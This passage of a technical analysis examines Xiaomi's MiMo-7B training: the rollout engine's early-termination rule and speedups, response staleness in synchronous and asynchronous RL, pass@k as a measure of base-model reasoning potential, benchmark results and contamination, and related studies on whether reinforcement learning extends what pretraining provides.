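The last component, early termination, determines when to stop generating responses. Stopping as soon as the batch is full would favour short answers. If half the responses take one minute and half take ten, and the batch needs half of the tasks now running, it fills after a minute with only short responses. The program would then abort all the long ones, and the same thing would happen at the next step. The policy would hardly ever learn from long solutions, or from the hard problems that tend to need them.

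To remove the bias, Xiaomi's team selected responses in the order they started. Waiting for every task and choosing at random would also remove it, but one long response that started late could delay the whole batch. Suppose a batch needs six responses, all ten tasks will be usable, and task 3 is very slow. The engine waits for task 3, takes tasks 1 to 6, and aborts any later task still running, whereas stopping at six finished responses would probably discard task 3. A response's length therefore doesn't affect whether it gets into the batch.

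### How much time the engine saved

The team measured the engine on 256 Nvidia H20 GPUs over five training steps chosen at random, adding one component at a time.

| Setup | Training speedup | GPU idle ratio | Sample waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dynamic sampling | 1.00× | 69.3% | 22.1% |
| With continuous rollout | 1.99× | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| With asynchronous rewards as well | 2.09× | 34.0% | 16.4% |
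| With early termination as well | 2.29× | 27.7% | 12.9% |
| No dynamic sampling | 2.45× | 70.8% | none listed |

The idle ratio is the average share of generation and scoring time that GPUs spent idle or working on aborted tasks. Sample waste is the number of surplus usable problems relative to the batch size. Continuous rollout accounts for most of the gain. The test ran for only five steps, and the speedups would change with response length and the share of usable problems.

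Training without dynamic sampling ran at 2.45× the speed of simple dynamic sampling because it needs only one round of generation per step, even though the GPUs were idle 70.8% of the time. But the team reports an average "sample pass rate" of 41% for these five steps, which seems to mean that 41% of problems were usable. If so, only about 210 problems in a batch of 512 would teach the policy anything. At 2.45× the speed, that is about 514 useful problems in the time simple dynamic sampling takes to produce 512, so the extra speed gains nothing. The full engine produces about 1,170 in the same time. The team also warned that problems with no learning signal shrink the effective batch and could make training unstable.

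With 41% of problems usable, two rounds of 512 would not fill the batch. Three rounds yield about 630 usable problems, 23% more than the batch needs, and the excess is wasted.

The engine made validation, the regular testing of the model during training, 1.96 times as fast. The GPU idle ratio fell from 65.8% to 32.9%, and since the run was also shorter, total idle GPU time fell to a quarter of what it had been. Validation starts a fixed set of problems all at once, so this gain came from scoring finished responses while others were still being generated.

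### Training on older responses

Most earlier solutions to the waiting problem used asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps generating while its parameters change. GPUs then rarely wait, but some responses come from an older version of the policy. Xiaomi's team avoided asynchronous training because it changes the algorithm and makes long responses stale. In synchronous training, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains, the policy about to be updated is the one that wrote the responses. MiMo-7B's responses still became slightly stale over the 16 updates on each batch, but none were reused in the next batch.

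Synchronous training was a common choice in 2025. *APRIL* (2025) describes fully asynchronous systems as still largely experimental, and *Seer* notes that many practitioners preferred synchronous training for its stability.

Later evidence suggests that a limited amount of staleness is less harmful than it looks. *DORA* (2026) analyzed 365,120 responses and found that those from the current policy were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those one version old. The gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems take longer to answer, so the policy is more likely to be updated before the response is finished. However, even a correct response can give a poor update if the policy has changed a lot since the response was generated.

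Discarding stale responses is also risky. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that it can disproportionately remove hard problems and shift training towards short, easy ones, much as stopping at a full batch would have done for MiMo-7B.

Xiaomi gave up strict synchrony in stages. For MiMo-V2-Flash, it extended the engine to pause very long responses at the end of a step and finish them under the updated policy. The team limited the age of these responses and their share of a batch, and reported much faster training with no loss of quality. MiMo-V2.6 uses fully asynchronous training with a staleness setting of 4. Each step covers about 25,000 responses, which average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, many times MiMo-7B's maximum length. Generation also often has to wait for software tools. At that scale, making every GPU wait for the slowest response would waste far more GPU time.

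To limit the harm from old responses, the team excludes tokens from the update if their GRPO probability ratio falls outside set bounds, initially 0.2 and 5. Pausing responses also adds computation, because after each update the system must reprocess the text so far before continuing.

The bias towards short responses also came back whenever a run started or restarted, because short responses finished first and filled the early batches. Xiaomi's team corrected for this by reusing, in the first batch, finished responses from slow types of task. The system used completed responses to predict how much memory new ones would need. After some restarts, most completed responses were short, so the system underestimated the memory needed, started too many tasks at once and ran out.

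## Where the reasoning comes from: the report's claim and the evidence

The Seamless Rollout Engine made reinforcement learning faster. *MiMo* claims that how much this training can improve a model depends on the base model's "inherent reasoning potential", and that developers can raise this potential during pretraining. The two claims need separate evidence, because reinforcement learning could depend heavily on the base model even if reasoning data in pretraining did not improve that model.

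### Measuring potential with pass@k

To estimate what a base model could do, the team measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It took this approach from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which had appeared a few weeks earlier. For each problem, researchers usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

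pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random include no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

Suppose one model always solves four problems out of ten and never solves the other six, so it scores 40% at every k. Another solves each of the ten 5% of the time, so it scores 5% at k = 1 but 99% at k = 100. The second model scores far lower on an ordinary test, but reinforcement learning can reward its occasional correct answers on all ten problems, rather than on only four.

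MiMo-7B-Base had a higher pass@k than every other base model in the comparison, including one with 32 billion parameters, on every benchmark and at every k. The gap widened as k grew, most clearly on LiveCodeBench. Some widening follows from how pass@k is calculated. If one model solves a problem 30% of the time and another 5%, the gap grows from 25 points at k = 1 to 57 at k = 4, then shrinks to 19 at k = 32. A gap that keeps growing at large k is more informative because it suggests there are problems that the weaker model almost never solves.

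### Uneven scores for the base model

The single-attempt scores are less consistent. This table compares MiMo-7B-Base with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Worked examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | MiMo-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 10.1 | 32.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 4.3 | 24.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (contest programming) | 0 | 5.0 | 32.9 |
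| MATH (competition mathematics, mostly easier) | 4 | 44.3 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 8 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 5 | 35.4 | 25.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning in language) | 3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

MiMo-7B-Base solved a third of AIME problems, so it ought to have solved far more than 37% of MATH. The prompts may explain much of this gap. With no examples (zero-shot), the model can write a long solution like those in its synthetic training data. With examples (few-shot), a base model tends to imitate the worked solutions in the prompt, which are usually short. MiMo-7B-Base trailed Qwen2.5-7B on every mathematics and code test that used examples, except one on predicting a program's output. Running MATH without examples would have shown whether the prompts were responsible, but the team didn't do this.

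Zero-shot tests, by contrast, can make a capable base model look weak. In Yue and colleagues' zero-shot test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and 74.4% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which is probably too few to teach it that much mathematics. Some of Qwen's deficit on AIME and LiveCodeBench may therefore come from badly formatted or unfinished answers. Such answers can't explain the whole gap if it keeps growing with k, since the model needs only one correct, well-formatted answer in k attempts.

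The GPQA-Diamond score is harder to excuse. The questions have four options, so 25.8% is about what guessing would achieve.

### From the base model to RL-0530

The scores of the finished models show how much each kind of later training added.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | 32.9 | 24.3 | 37.4 | 32.9 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 56.4 | 46.3 | 93.6 | 49.1 |
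| MiMo-7B-SFT (500,000 examples) | 58.7 | 44.3 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 68.2 | 55.4 | 95.8 | 57.8 |
| Second SFT model (6 million examples) | 68.3 | 50.9 | 94.8 | 53.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | 80.1 | 70.2 | 97.2 | 60.9 |

The base model's MATH500 score is identical to its few-shot MATH score, so the two are probably the same measurement, and the rise to 93.6 comes partly from a change of prompt.

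RL-Zero and the first SFT model scored about the same in mathematics. The 2.3-point gap between them on AIME 2024 is less than one of the test's 30 problems. Reinforcement learning alone thus did roughly as much for the base model as training it to imitate 500,000 written answers, which is decent evidence that the base model had already learned a lot that was useful for reasoning. But SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone on every test.

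The team also tried a much lighter SFT, hoping to skip the first steps of RL-Zero, in which the model mostly learned to put the final answer where the scoring program looks for it. The lightly tuned model started ahead of RL-Zero but fell behind after about 500 steps. It improved at about the same rate as MiMo-7B-RL but from a lower starting point, and finished well below it. The team doesn't give the size of the light dataset or explain the failure. Perhaps a few examples narrow the range of solutions that the model tries without teaching it enough new ones.

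For RL-0530, the team changed the SFT data, the update method and the length limit. Using twelve times as many SFT examples was enough on its own to match MiMo-7B-RL on AIME 2024, raising the score about as much as the whole original reinforcement learning run had. The larger dataset alone was not enough to match MiMo-7B-RL on AIME 2025 or LiveCodeBench.

The new update method was on-policy, meaning that it updated the policy once per batch instead of 16 times, which made clipping unnecessary. The team had found that ordinary GRPO tended to stop improving early. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model that Xiaomi built from MiMo-7B-Base, compares the two methods on text-only reasoning. Ordinary GRPO learned faster at first but levelled off at around 20,000 training samples, while the on-policy version kept improving.

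The team raised the length limit to 38,000 tokens and then to 48,000, and reports that each increase helped. It tested RL-0530 at 48,000 tokens and the other models at 32,000, so some of the last gain may come from the extra length at test time. It published no run that separates the effect of the length limit from that of the on-policy updates. With both changes, the AIME 2024 score rose from 68.3 to 80.1, just above the 79.8 that Xiaomi's model card lists for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

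The original report mainly compares MiMo-7B-RL with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. MiMo-7B-RL beat o1-mini on AIME 2025 (55.4 to 50.7), LiveCodeBench v5 (57.8 to 53.8) and the newer LiveCodeBench v6 (49.3 to 46.8). It was well behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge (58.6 to 80.3), and on following precise instructions (61.0 to 84.8). The technical report describes these results as "surpassing" o1-mini, and the model card describes them as "matching" it. The mathematics and code scores were very good for a model of this size in May 2025, but both they and the o1-mini comparison are now dated.

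None of the listed evaluations covers safety. AlignBench, which the team added for RL-0530, measures the quality of general Chinese dialogue, despite its name. Anyone can download the models, but there is no data on how they respond to dangerous requests.

### What Xiaomi's own results can't settle

Xiaomi published no base model trained without the reasoning data, so its scores can't show how much that data contributed. Comparing MiMo-7B-Base with Qwen2.5-7B doesn't isolate the data's effect, because the two models differ in nearly every respect. The report also states that RL-Zero outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning from a 32-billion-parameter base. That comparison is closer to the right test, but the report omits the larger model from its results tables and doesn't describe how it was trained.

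The base model's advantage in mathematics looks smaller after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions, scored 55.5 on AIME 2024. That is only 3 points below MiMo-7B-SFT, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had been 23 points behind MiMo-7B-Base. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning data differed and DeepSeek did not start from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Still, fine-tuning on long solutions may supply much of what MiMo-7B-Base gained from training on them earlier. In programming, the gap stayed large, with DeepSeek's model scoring 37.6 on LiveCodeBench v5 and MiMo-7B-SFT scoring 52.3.

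Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. The team removed benchmark questions from the SFT and reinforcement learning data, but for the pretraining data it reports only deduplication and quality filtering. AIME 2024 questions had been online for about a year. The synthetic data could also include worked solutions to test questions.

Newer tests make this less worrying. LiveCodeBench v6 covers February to May 2025. Xiaomi released the models on 30 April, and SFT and reinforcement learning had followed pretraining by then, so few of those problems can have reached the pretraining corpus. MiMo-7B-Base scored 29.1 on v6, compared with 32.9 on v5, while DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model fell from 53.1 to 31.9. AIME 2025 took place in February, so it provides weaker evidence, but MiMo-7B-RL scored 12.8 points lower on it than on AIME 2024, and o1-mini, which was released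 before the 2025 contest, scored 12.9 points lower. Memorised questions may have helped a little, but they probably don't explain the main result.

### Experiments that varied the pretraining data

*Front-Loading Reasoning* includes the control that Xiaomi's report lacks. Researchers at Nvidia and several universities pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used only the general corpus. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were reasoning data, mainly questions with worked answers. All four then went through SFT, and two also went through reinforcement learning.

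After all three phases, the model with the broadest reasoning data in pretraining averaged 56.7% over eight benchmarks, and the one with none averaged 37.9%. On AIME 2024, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. Doubling the second model's SFT data raised its average before reinforcement learning from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data.

This strongly supports putting reasoning data into pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model given reasoning data early was also given more of it. The early data came to a fifth of a trillion tokens, or 200 billion. The extra SFT set had 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, so it held at most about 157 billion tokens and probably far fewer.

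The same experiment helps explain why potential is hard to measure. Adding a small set of high-quality solutions to a large, varied set of reasoning data left the average score straight after pretraining unchanged at 64.1%, but raised the average after SFT by 4.3 points. A base model can apparently have an advantage that its own scores don't show, which fits the failure of Xiaomi's light SFT.

Xiaomi found a similar effect in its vision-language model, though with weaker evidence. In the last of four pretraining stages, the team added a lot of long synthetic reasoning. Scores rose by 9 points on MMMU, a test of questions about images, by 14 on locating items on a computer screen, and by 16 on olympiad problems. Average responses on MMMU grew from 680 tokens to about 2,500. But according to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, the same stage also quadrupled the context length, raised the learning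 rate, and added new long documents and high-resolution images, with no control run to isolate the effect of the reasoning data. The team also calls this stage "long-context SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), so it is debatable whether the gains should be credited to pretraining.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Yue and colleagues tested the other half of Xiaomi's claim. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, training raised the share of held-out competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1%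 to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If so, Xiaomi's team was right that the base model sets the limit. But the team published pass@k curves only for base models, so the report doesn't show whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the range of problems MiMo-7B could solve.

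Distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model clearly and consistently beat its base model across the pass@k curve, which Yue and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned new ways of reasoning. Xiaomi's synthetic data is the same kind of text, used in pretraining instead. One would expect a high pass@k from a base model already trained on stronger models' work, so "inherent" is an odd word for MiMo-7B's potential.

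All of this relies on pass@k, which has weaknesses as a measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern in coding, where a program has to pass every test, and the coding results showed the same pattern.

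More varied answers can also raise pass@k at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the base model still scored higher, so variety explains only part of the gap. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 256 about 8% of the time. Pass@k is a reasonable measure of what reinforcement learning could reinforce, but it is a poor measure of usefulness, because a user who wants one answer gains little from a correct one hidden among hundreds of wrong ones.

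Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems, so they knew what the training data contained. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that size, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points.

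They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to the new setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when 1% of the pretraining data was such problems, but not when the share was 0.1% or zero. So reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, but only from skills that pretraining has introduced. This conclusion is close to Xiaomi's position, and the experiment isolates the cause far better than anything in the MiMo-7B report. However, tiny models doing artificial arithmetic may not behave like MiMo-7B.

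They then divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a late phase of next-token prediction on harder problems. On the hardest problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. The last two stages of MiMo-7B's pretraining played a role similar to mid-training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that a better training procedure can raise the limit. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved, fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. On average, this procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it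 by 0.5 points. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models could solve 226. The totals imply that they could no longer solve about 38 others that the starting models had solved.

The average for ordinary reinforcement learning combines very different results. The training cut one Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. The starting scores are suspiciously low, though, which makes the Qwen3-8B gain weaker evidence against the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit. Three of the five models scored 0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt, including one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the test may have missed answers because of formatting or a length limit. Some of the gains could then come from fixing that problem.

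The teacher's solutions make the result harder to interpret, because Cai and colleagues report no run with only the teaching or only the curriculum. Each round used only a few dozen of these solutions, but they were for problems at the edge of the model's ability. As with MiMo-7B, a stronger model supplied some of the reasoning that reinforcement learning then strengthened.
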